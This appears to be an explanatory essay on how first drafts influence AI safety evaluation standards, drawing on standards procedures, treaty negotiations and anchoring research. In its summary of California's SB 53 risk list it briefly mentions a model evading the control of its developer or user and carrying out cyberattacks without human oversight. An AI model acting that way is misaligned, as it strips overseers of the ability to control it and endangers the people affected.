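# How First Drafts Shape AI Safety Evaluation Standards

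## What an AI safety evaluation standard decides, and how one is written

An AI safety evaluation standard is a shared document that sets out how developers test an AI model for danger and how they judge the results. Some are voluntary and some have the law behind them. Whoever writes one has to settle two things: the risk list, meaning the dangers a developer must test for, and the pass criterion, meaning the rule that turns test results into "acceptable" or "not acceptable". An invented clause about cyberattacks contains both:

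> Before release, the developer shall test whether the model helps people without security training break into a company network. The developer may release the model if, in a trial, the success rate of people using it is at most five percentage points higher than that of people using only a search engine.

The first sentence puts one danger on the risk list but leaves out others. A developer could comply without ever checking whether the model speeds up a skilled attacker or attacks networks on its own. The second sentence sets the pass criterion. The five-point threshold could as easily be two or ten. The comparison matters as much as the number. If the control group used last year's model instead of a search engine, a slightly better new model would pass, however much both models help. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall"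 marks a requirement in a European standard and "should" only a recommendation. Changing "shall" to "should" would therefore make the cyberattack test optional.

Older safety-critical industries write their pass criteria as probabilities of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is considered unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. The review treats finding the risks and setting the criteria as separate steps, each with its own unsolved problems. So a standard might adopt a drafter's list of risks but not their criteria, or the reverse.

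The models at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's frontier AI statute, copied in AGORA's database as *California SB 53* (2025), defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the EU's nearest legal category, the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", starts at a tenth of that, 10²⁵, and the European Commission can also designate models itself.

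An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of exam questions, a simulated network to break into, or a trial like the one in the invented clause. A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer has to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, covers twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI undertakes to hold back a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, so whether the model passes depends on somebody's judgement about the safeguards as well as on the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues object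 that thresholds of this kind use capability as a stand-in for risk, and often neglect outside factors such as who is trying to cause harm.

### The documents that act as standards

The least formal kind of standard is the company safety framework, a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers can rewrite their frameworks, and different developers list different risks. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation as a danger, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not. On its own, a framework is a voluntary commitment, but SB 53 now requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write one, publish it and comply with it, or face civil penalties.

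A statute binds directly, but its authors may settle only half of the matter. California's legislators wrote the risk list themselves. They defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
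- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, the cyberattack item does not cover someone who breaks into networks by directing the model at every step, which is the case the invented clause covers. The legislators left the pass criterion to the companies, each of which defines its own thresholds.

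Codes of practice rank below statutes. A code gives detail on how to meet a law, and companies choose whether to sign it. The EU has one for general-purpose models. The obligations behind it apply even to developers that don't sign, and they became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Voluntary consensus standards come from committees of experts and national delegations, especially at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They have no legal force until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. Even a weak reference can matter. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but not to follow any particular standard.

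A harmonised standard is a European consensus standard with legal effect. The European Commission requests it, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC develop it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses another method must defend that method line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai put it, which is a strong reason to adopt whatever the committee wrote.

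CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard under the EU's AI Act. The standard deals with quality management, or how a provider of AI systems organises its work, rather than which dangerous capabilities to test for. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

Government guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, is advice, but it can become binding. California's SB 53 allows a state office to designate federal guidance on incident reporting as an alternative way to comply. A developer who chooses that route and then falls short of the guidance breaks the law.

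Because these documents refer to one another, the risk list and the pass criterion for a single model may come from different authors. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that general standards for AI systems specify methods and leave the numbers to documents for each sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that a general standard can pass every stage of approval while its most contested number is still unwritten.

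### From proposal to publication

The joint *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) describes the stages a consensus standard goes through. The voters are national standards bodies, and those that actively take part in a committee are called its participating members.

| Stage | Who writes text | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer | Vote, normally within 12 weeks; two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve |
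| Working draft | The project leader and the experts in a working group | Nominate experts to the group |
| Committee draft | Usually the same group, revising | Comment, for at least eight weeks |
| Enquiry draft | Usually the same group, after the vote | Vote yes, no or abstain within 12 weeks, with comments |
| Final draft | Nobody; the rules bar technical changes | Vote within six weeks |
| Revision | A working group, once the committee reopens the text | Propose a revision, then comment and vote as before |

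The proposer is in a stronger position than the table suggests. Under the rules, proposers are to make every effort to supply a first working draft, and to supply at least an outline. They also nominate a project leader, and the committee considers that nomination when it appoints one. So the party that wanted the standard usually provides its earliest text and a candidate to run the project. National bodies can propose projects, as can other committees, the management of ISO and IEC, and certain non-profit membership organisations with "category A" liaison status. An individual company has to go through one of these.

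Once the project is running, the working group writes the text. Its experts serve in a personal capacity, and a non-profit with a lower grade of liaison status can join them but cannot lead. To widen the document's scope, the group needs the agreement of two-thirds of the participating members who vote.

The drafter next resolves the comments, accepting, rejecting or rewriting what others have submitted. The rules require an answer to every comment, but a comment need not be accepted. The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership also decides which interests those are. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

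By the time of the enquiry vote, national bodies have little room to change the draft. A national body may not make a yes vote conditional on changes. If it objects only to the pass criterion, it can vote yes and hope that the leadership acts on its comment, or vote no to the whole document. An enquiry draft passes when two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Deadlines also make large rewrites difficult, because a project lapses if it has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

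The process continues after publication, but more slowly. The committee must review a first edition within five years and may reopen it sooner. If it chooses an amendment instead of a full revision, only the amended parts are open to comment.

The public can comment on drafts only late in the process, if at all. The AI Standards Hub notes that ISO and the British standards body BSI open their drafts to public comment, whereas some other bodies show drafts only to members or selected stakeholders. In Europe, Nannini and colleagues found that six of the seven main draft standards for the AI Act were still confidential working documents in early 2026, so outsiders could not object to their wording. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced in October 2025 that, for fast-tracked standards, the committee would skip the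 final vote after a positive enquiry vote, publish the standard, and deal with the comments in the next version. Under that rule, a commenter can change the first edition only by helping to defeat the draft at the enquiry vote. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

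### Dangers that nobody discusses

Political scientists call the advantage that a drafter may hold at these early stages agenda-setting power, or power over which questions a group takes up. The classic account of it comes from a dispute about who runs American towns. Sociologists kept finding that a few people held power, while political scientists kept finding that many did. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that people also exercise power when they use a community's values, institutions and procedures to confine decisions to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making, and thought it at least as important as the decisions that researchers had been studying.

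Suppose the drafter of the invented clause writes nothing about manipulation, the danger on which the company frameworks disagree. A reader who finds five percentage points too lax can propose two in a single line. Adding a test for manipulation takes more work, because a reader has to notice the omission, define manipulation, find a workable test and suggest a pass criterion. If the committee decides that the addition widens the scope, it also needs a two-thirds majority. Most likely the committee never votes on whether to test for manipulation, so the published standard contains no record of a decision to leave it out.

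*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) points out a difficulty with this kind of argument. The word "nondecision" covers both covert control and a more general bias in how a community works. A danger may be missing from a standard because the drafter kept it out or because nobody in the field was thinking about it, and the finished text looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires a record of someone raising the danger and of what happened next.

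An omission is not always final, either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, records that the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Both institutions had the power to write law, and a commenter on a technical standard has no comparable right.

### Three routes to influence and a rival view

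A first draft, the earliest full text that others are asked to comment on or amend, could shape the final standard in at least three ways. The first is procedural. The working group might reject the comment asking for two points instead of five, and the national bodies would then have to vote yes or no on the whole document. The second is psychological. A committee member who would have said "one point" unprompted may settle for four after reading "five". The third is the effort of writing an alternative. Someone who thinks the trial itself is the wrong test would have to design another one and draft the clause around it, and most people who comment on standards have neither the time nor the staff to do that.

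The rival view is that drafts matter much less than they appear to, because strong parties get most of what they want whoever writes the first draft. If a large AI developer proposes the five-point rule and it survives to publication, the reason may be the developer's draft or its influence in the industry. Counting how much of the draft survives does not show which. A shrewd drafter leaves out whatever the others would refuse, so a text that passes almost unchanged may even come from a weak drafter who conceded everything beforehand.

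The two views could be tested against each other by changing the drafter or the starting text while keeping the strength of the parties the same. Experimenters can do this by assigning starting points at random. In real negotiations, the closest equivalent is a case where a weak party happened to write first, or a strong one had to work from somebody else's text. If the rival view is right, the outcome in such cases should reflect the strong party's preferences rather than the draft.

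## Negotiating from a single text

Mediators often give one person control of the draft on purpose. In the one-text procedure, also called the single negotiating text, one drafter holds the only document and everyone else criticises it instead of tabling their own. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981). They illustrated it with an architect whose two clients want different houses. The architect asks each client what they need, sketches a plan, asks what is wrong with it and redraws it. The clients decide only at the end, when the architect asks whether to build. Howard Raiffa treated the method more formally in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982).

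Vantage Partners' *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* (2002), a consultancy's guide, sets out seven steps:

1. Choose a drafter or a small drafting team, preferably people with no direct stake who care more about reaching an agreement than about its exact terms.
2. Explain the procedure to the parties. (The guide treats this step as optional.)
3. Interview each party about what it needs and why, and treat its preferred solution as a clue to those needs.
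4. Write a rough draft. Leave some headings empty and contested figures blank ("$X").
5. Ask every party what would be wrong with such an agreement. Don't defend the draft, and don't accept edits.
6. Revise and ask again, without promising anyone what the next version will contain, until the text stops improving or time runs out.
7. Present the final text and ask each party for a yes or a no to the whole.

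The parties can speak freely in the middle steps, because criticising a draft doesn't commit them to anything. But the drafter alone decides which criticisms to act on, and the parties vote only once, when the only alternative to the draft is no agreement.

The guide prefers a disinterested drafter, but this advice is hard to follow in practice, and even the guide's own worked example doesn't follow it. In an imaginary dispute over a pipeline, an energy company's vice-president for gas marketing writes the first text without asking anyone's permission, and wins almost everyone's agreement after seven more rounds. People with a stake are most likely to volunteer to write the draft, as the proposers of ISO standards do.

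### The Law of the Sea, 1975 to 1982

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 to write one treaty covering almost every use of the oceans. The delegates had no draft, only a long list of issues and many rival proposals. In April 1975 they asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write a single text each. According to a history by the United Nations (2014), the chairmen had no instructions on substance and could choose among the proposals or write something of their own. Together they produced more than 300 articles. In a note to the *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), the conference president stressed that the text was informal and did not prejudice any delegation's position.

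A group of American legal experts doubted that the disclaimer would have much effect. They wrote in *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976) that first drafts "often tend to take on a life of their own". Delegates treat such a text as almost agreed unless somebody objects strongly, and they concentrate on details of wording. The chairmen issued a revised version in May 1976, the conference's officers merged the parts into a composite text in July 1977, and three more revisions followed by 1980. The conference adopted the treaty on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

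Most of the first text's structure survived in the 1982 treaty. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, listed ten main elements of the agreement they saw in the first text, and all ten have a counterpart in the treaty. The elements include a 12-mile territorial sea, a 200-mile economic zone, unimpeded passage through straits and a special status for island nations. This at first seems to be strong evidence that a first draft shapes the final text.

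The survival of the ten elements proves little about the draft's influence, because to a large extent the chairmen wrote down a deal that was already forming. Stevenson and Oxman, who had both represented the United States at the talks, described the elements as a possible agreement that had been emerging for several years. Much of the second committee's text came from informal groups, such as the group of legal experts from some 40 nations chaired by Jens Evensen of Norway.

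The articles on deep-seabed mining are more informative, because their first draft favoured one side. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 100 developing countries, wanted a new international Authority to control the mining. The industrial countries, which had the money and technology, wanted guaranteed access. Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who chaired the working group, had tried a "parallel system" that gave some sites to states and others to the Authority, but the Group of 77 rejected it and he removed it. Pinto's later compromise on how to run the Authority never reached the official text either. Stevenson and Oxman blamed a missed deadline. The American experts reported that the committee's chairman, Paul Engo of Cameroon, had extensively rewritten Pinto's draft in the Group of 77's favour.

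This case comes close to testing the rival view that strong parties get their way whoever drafts, because the materially weaker side had the first draft and the stronger side had to work from it. The stronger side later regained most of what the draft had denied it. The 1982 treaty contains a parallel system, under which states and companies can mine alongside the Authority's own enterprise. The United States still voted against the treaty, and a further agreement in 1994 moved the seabed rules closer to what the industrial countries wanted. Some details of the 1975 text lasted, including a 36-member governing Council, though the rules on who sits on it changed.

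### Camp David, 1978

The drafter at Camp David was a superpower, the United States. President Jimmy Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel there on 5 September 1978. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, drafted an American text on 9 September, according to the State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*. Fisher and Ury count about 23 drafts over the summit's thirteen days. Sadat and Begin signed two agreements on 17 September, a general framework for peace and one for the Sinai peninsula.

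The general framework's opening hardly changed. The American version of 10 September, *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David* (1978), introduces the three leaders and invites other parties to join in the same words as the signed *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978). But the American preamble begins with the four wars of the previous thirty years, while the signed one first names UN Security Council Resolution 242 as the agreed basis for a settlement.

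Carter wrote the Sinai draft himself. The copy in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* shows that he changed the earliest date for Israel's first withdrawal from six months after the peace treaty to three. The signed clause follows his corrected wording almost exactly, including the line from El Arish to Ras Muhammad. A drafter can sometimes get agreement by leaving out the hardest question. The signed frameworks omit Jerusalem, which had made both leaders emotional, and the three governments set out their positions on it in separate letters.

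The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Carter calling himself a "mediator and active negotiator". Egypt and Israel both wanted American support, so the draft's influence in this case cannot be separated from that of the country that wrote it.

### Why the end depends on the start

A starting text can matter even when the drafter is neutral and every party is free to object. Suppose, for example, that a developer and a government are negotiating a standard with two possible clauses, one requiring outside testing of the model and the other requiring the developer to publish its results. The developer dislikes either clause alone, because outside testing without publication takes time and earns no public trust, while publication without outside testing invites suspicion. With both clauses, the developer earns enough trust to justify the effort. The payoffs below are scores for how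 much each side likes the outcome, and a change goes in only if both sides prefer it.

| Starting draft | Payoffs (developer, government) | What happens when the drafter changes one clause | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clause | 3, 3 | Adding either clause cuts the developer's payoff to 2, so the developer refuses | Neither |
| Outside testing only | 2, 4 | Adding publication raises both payoffs to 5 | Both |
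| Published results only | 2, 4 | Adding outside testing raises both payoffs to 5 | Both |
| Both clauses | 5, 5 | Removing either clause hurts both sides | Both |

Both sides would be better off with both clauses, but a negotiation that starts with neither and changes one clause at a time never adopts them, because each small change makes the text worse for someone. Mathematicians call such a text a local optimum. The drafter could propose both clauses together, but would have to know that they need to be combined. The interviews in the one-text procedure are partly a way to find that out.

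Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, studied the same problem by simulation, with 100 yes/no clauses and therefore about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Two simulated parties each received a table of random values between −1 and +1, one for each pairing of clauses. A party's payoff was the sum of the values for the clauses present:

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

Here Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if not, and Hᵢⱼ is the value to that party of having clauses i and j together. A simulated mediator started from a random contract and added or removed one clause at a time. If both parties accepted the change, the mediator continued from the new contract. Otherwise it returned to the last one they had both accepted.

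Some parties were "hill-climbers", which accepted a contract only if it was better for them than the last agreed one. Two hill-climbers reached on average 98% of the best possible joint payoff when the clauses were independent of one another, but only 87% when the clauses interacted. They typically settled after about 100 proposals, at the first contract they reached that no further proposal improved for both. In the run that Klein and colleagues present as typical, the mediator found only two contracts that were improvements for both parties.

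More flexible parties did better together. "Annealers" sometimes accepted a loss, with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where ΔU is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation, so they conceded readily at first and rarely at the end. Two annealers reached 98% of the best joint payoff, though they needed about 800 proposals. An annealer paired with a hill-climber got 51% of its own best result, while the hill-climber got 99%. Each party therefore does better by being stubborn, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are stubborn than if both are flexible. Changing tactics later helped only partly, because the first 100 proposals settled 40 to 60% of the final joint payoff.

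Klein and colleagues made the mediator flexible instead. It sometimes kept working on a draft that the parties had rejected, and it asked them to mark each vote as strong or weak. The joint payoff rose to about 99% of the best possible. A party could then gain by exaggerating its votes, which hurt the honest party, until the mediator limited how far either party could get ahead in contested decisions.

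These simulations show what parties lose by getting stuck, but not how much power a drafter has. The mediator had no preferences, and Klein and colleagues did not report how the result for one pair of parties changed with the starting contract. A drafter who knew the parties' interests could presumably choose a starting contract that led to the result the drafter wanted, and the parties might not resist. In a later program of the same type, described in *Automated Negotiation for Resource Assignment in Wireless Surveillance Sensor Networks*, hill-climbers automatically accept the mediator's first contract because they have no earlier agreement to compare it with.

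### The power of the chair

In diplomacy, the drafter is often the chair. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, argued that theories of negotiation had overlooked this position. In the standard models, players differ in what they want, what they know and what they can fall back on, but no player controls the procedure. The models also tend to assume that the players will find any deal worth making. Tallberg instead assumed that large negotiations often fail even when such a deal exists, and argued that governments appoint chairs to prevent this.

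*Issue Salience and Controversy* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2015) builds on Tallberg's account. A chair manages the agenda, brokers compromises, and learns in private meetings what each party could accept. That knowledge helps the chair find a deal and, when several are possible, steer the parties towards the one the chair prefers. The parties protect themselves with voting rules, oversight and an expectation of neutrality.

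Blavoukos and Bourantonis examined four UN cases in which a chair pushed a personal or national preference on a controversial issue. Two of the chairs failed. In 1977, Engo circulated a seabed text that departed considerably from a compromise both sides had accepted as a basis for talks. The conference responded by making several officers jointly responsible for revisions and agreeing to allow only changes with widespread and substantial support. In 1997, the Malaysian president of the UN General Assembly presented a plan to reform the Security Council, but it collapsed because many non-aligned countries objected. One of their complaints was that the president had no mandate to present it as the middle ground.

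The most successful drafters in the study were the United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the disarmament talks of the 1960s. They presented versions of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with little real negotiation and made some concessions in a final draft shortly before a deadline in March 1968. The committee decided by unanimity, so any member could have refused, but none did. Blavoukos and Bourantonis attribute this to the co-chairs' political weight as well as their monopoly on drafting. The case fits the rival view at least as well as Tallberg's.

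### When parties refuse the text

The best-known refusal of a single text came at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. About a week before it opened, the Danish hosts secretly discussed a compromise text with twenty to thirty countries. The press published it on the summit's second day. According to *Bad COP and Not Much “Hopenhagen”* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), developing countries objected that the text weakened the distinction between their obligations and those of rich countries. Brazil, China, India and Sudan also argued that a host could introduce a text only if the parties asked for one.

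By the second week the official text was several hundred pages long, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements. The Danish presidency announced two new texts, supposedly based on the official ones, and delegates rejected them without seeing them. One participant thought the proposal well balanced, but by then few trusted the Danes. The delegates spent a whole day deciding which texts to use and went back to the official ones. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa eventually settled a short accord in a private room, and the full conference only "took note" of it. The accord included a goal of limiting warming to 2°C, which had also been in the leaked text, and it later shaped the Paris Agreement. Parts of a rejected text can therefore appear in later agreements, although the 2°C figure did not originate with the Danes.

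A year later in Cancún, the Mexican hosts promised that there would be "no Mexican text", opened their small meetings to all, and got an agreement. For *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) interviewed 55 negotiators, officials and observers about the two summits. All of them said the Danish process lacked transparency, while 76% called the Mexican process transparent. Monheim argues that the management of the talks made a major difference, because the countries' power and interests had hardly changed. The comparison is helpful, but Cancún could build on the compromises made in Copenhagen, and people may remember a process more kindly when it succeeded. Mirasola (2019) also points out in *The Role of Secretariats in International Negotiations* that the Mexican chair declared consensus over Bolivia's explicit objection.

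A mandate to write the draft does not guarantee its acceptance either. In the UN talks on a plastics treaty, delegates had agreed to start from a text by their chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador. In Geneva in August 2025, he presented a new draft that left out limits on plastic production, which many countries considered the point of the treaty. Those countries rejected the draft, and oil-producing states complained that it crossed their own red lines. A revised version followed in the last hours of the meeting, but delegates did not accept it as a basis for further talks, and the session ended without a treaty.

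Secrecy and the lack of a mandate made refusal more likely in these cases, but the refusing countries also preferred no agreement to the one on offer, and consensus rules let them block it. A small minority cannot block a draft in a standards committee, so a drafter there can disappoint some members and still get the draft approved, which a treaty chair usually can't do.

### What competing drafts cost and gain

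One remedy is to let somebody else write a draft too. In the example with two clauses, a rival draft containing both would have shown the parties a text they both preferred, which they could not have reached by amending the empty draft one clause at a time. A rival draft also shows what the first one leaves out or plays down, as happened at Copenhagen when Brazil, South Africa, India and China answered the Danish text with their own. Their draft kept the strict division between rich and poor countries and demanded that developed countries cut their emissions by 40% by 2020.

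Competing drafts take up time and cause confusion. The Law of the Sea delegates asked for a single text because they had too many proposals to negotiate from, and negotiators in Copenhagen lost a day just choosing a text. Writing a full alternative also takes staff and expertise, so competing drafts mainly help those who already have both.

Introducing alternatives early provides some of the benefit with less effort. Mirasola advises the secretariats that run large negotiations to keep the discussion wide-ranging for as long as possible, so that the parties don't settle on a mediocre outcome. Vantage Partners suggest putting several approaches into the first draft, or trying radically different ones in successive early drafts. The second committee at the Law of the Sea conference began its 1975 session with a paper that set out a limited number of alternatives on virtually every issue, and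 its chairman produced a single text eight weeks later. Stevenson and Oxman credited that paper with making orderly negotiation possible. A standards committee could get alternatives for just the pass criterion by asking two experts to draft it separately before the working group settles on one version.

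## Anchoring on the first number or wording

Committee members who read the same draft of a pass criterion all start from its number, whereas two experts who draft one separately cannot influence each other's numbers. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just read, so a committee member who reads "five percentage points" might settle for four. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the number an anchor.

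*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

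Researchers often measure the strength of an anchor with an anchoring index, the gap between two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors. An index of 0% means that people ignored the anchor, and 100% means that their estimates shifted as much as the anchor did. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a 55-point gap between anchors produced a 20-point gap between estimates, an index of 36%. If the index were the same in a committee, raising the number in the draft from two percentage points to seven would raise the typical member's preferred threshold by almost two points.

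Tversky and Kahneman gave no sample size for this experiment, but anchoring has since held up better than many findings in psychology. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 12 studies with 6,344 people in 36 separate samples (*Investigating variation in replicability*, 2014). Participants estimated four quantities, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, after reading a figure that was clearly too low or too high. Depending on the question, the two groups' average answers differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The anchoring study they were repeating, which had a different design, had found 0.93. All four anchoring effects appeared in every sample, while two other well-known effects in the project did not replicate.

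However, few people know the population of Chicago, and someone who knows it doesn't need an anchor. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues suspected that the effect was stronger in some samples than in others because the samples differed in this knowledge. Members of a standards committee know their subject, so experiments with experts are a better guide.

### Experts and the price of a house

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1987. Plous describes it in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent twenty minutes looking round a house for sale. Each had a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including nearby house prices. The packets were identical except for the house's listing price, which the researchers set about 4% or 11 to 12% above or below an independent appraisal. One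 of the two houses in the study was appraised at $135,000, and the agents' average estimates for it were as follows.

| Listing price in the packet | Appraised value | Recommended selling price | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 | $123,818 |

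The agents' appraisals rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, an index of 49%. But most of the rise came between the two lowest prices, and the agents who saw $139,900 gave slightly lower appraisals than those who saw $129,900. For this house at least, low listing prices reduced the estimates more than high ones increased them. Only about one agent in ten listed the listing price among their three main reasons.

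A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% among professional agents, so expertise doesn't remove the effect, at least for house prices. Having thought about a question before doesn't remove it either. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those first asked whether the chance was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than people given no anchor, and those first asked about 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Concern about nuclear war and familiarity with the issue seemed to make no difference to the effect.

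### First offers in negotiations

People who write standards also bargain over them, and in bargaining the anchor comes from someone with an interest in the result. In three experiments reported in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal, and the size of that offer strongly predicted the final price.

Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* reports that Galinsky and other colleagues later found the same advantage in negotiations over several issues and in negotiations where one party was much weaker than the other. The weaker negotiators did better by making the first offer, which counts against the view that strong parties get their way whoever writes first.

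The newest synthesis makes the advantage of going first less certain. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, people who made the first offer did better than those who responded by 0.42 standard deviations. *The start of the deal*, an article about the same research from the business school IMD, reports that this means the first mover wins roughly 60% of negotiations, compared with 50% by chance. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. When Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this, their estimates ranged from 0.32 to −0.13, so the true advantage may be small or even zero.

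There is stronger evidence that the size of the first offer matters. Ambitious first offers beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations. The corrections lowered this figure too, in one case to 0.32, and one of the corrected figures was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two new experiments with 2,121 people, registering their predictions in advance. In one, participants could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, and the opening price explained about 13% of the variation in the buyers' first replies. It explained about 7% in the other experiment, which involved the sale of a café with several issues to settle. For a safety standard, this suggests that the number in the first draft matters more than who proposed it, and that the number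 has less influence when members can trade it against many other clauses.

### Why anchors work

Researchers still disagree about what causes anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In a supporting experiment, they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

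In four studies with 898 people, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) could not confirm that hurrying people leaves their answers even closer to an anchor. The model they tested in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* predicts this effect because it assumes that people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. In the two studies where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, anchoring disappeared. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, but they still think some other theory of adjustment is the most promising.

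According to another account, selective recall, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. In *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (HBS Working Knowledge), Galinsky argued that a high price drew the estate agents' attention to the spacious rooms and new roof, and a low price to the small yard and old furnace. By this account, a committee member who reads "five percentage points" would start thinking of reasons why five is tolerable. But other researchers have failed to replicate a key result behind the theory. In the experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, buyers who received a higher opening price even reported thinking less about the good points of what they were buying, possibly because the price had annoyed them.

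People may also treat an anchor as information. One of the studies repeated in Many Labs asked people how much television they watched each day. One group's answer scale ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours, and the other's ran from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. More people in the second group reported watching over two and a half hours, which suggests that they took the scale as a guide to what was normal. This cannot explain the effect of the wheel of fortune, which was visibly random, or the results of an experiment by George Quattrone and colleagues, described by Plous. In that experiment, people considered whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and anchors this absurd worked as well as plausible ones.

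For a committee, though, the most natural explanation is that members treat the anchor as information, which is often reasonable. A member may assume that whoever wrote "five" had data behind it. If that is why the number has influence, the drafter could reduce its influence by stating where it came from, especially if it was a guess. If the cause is selective recall or insufficient adjustment, such a note would probably help much less.

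### From numbers to wording

Standards are mostly text, and the evidence on anchoring is thinner for text than for numbers. Quattrone and colleagues gave people randomly chosen essays for or against an arms-control treaty, and the essays shifted their opinions. Plous counts this as anchoring, but ordinary persuasion would explain it equally well.

The choice of verb can matter even when the meaning stays the same. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. When Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gap was larger. Someone drafting an evaluation standard can write that a developer "may release the model if" the test result is below a threshold or "shall not release the model if" the result is above it. The survey suggests that people are more willing to withhold permission than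 to impose a ban, so a drafter who wants a strict threshold might win more support by writing it as a condition for permission.

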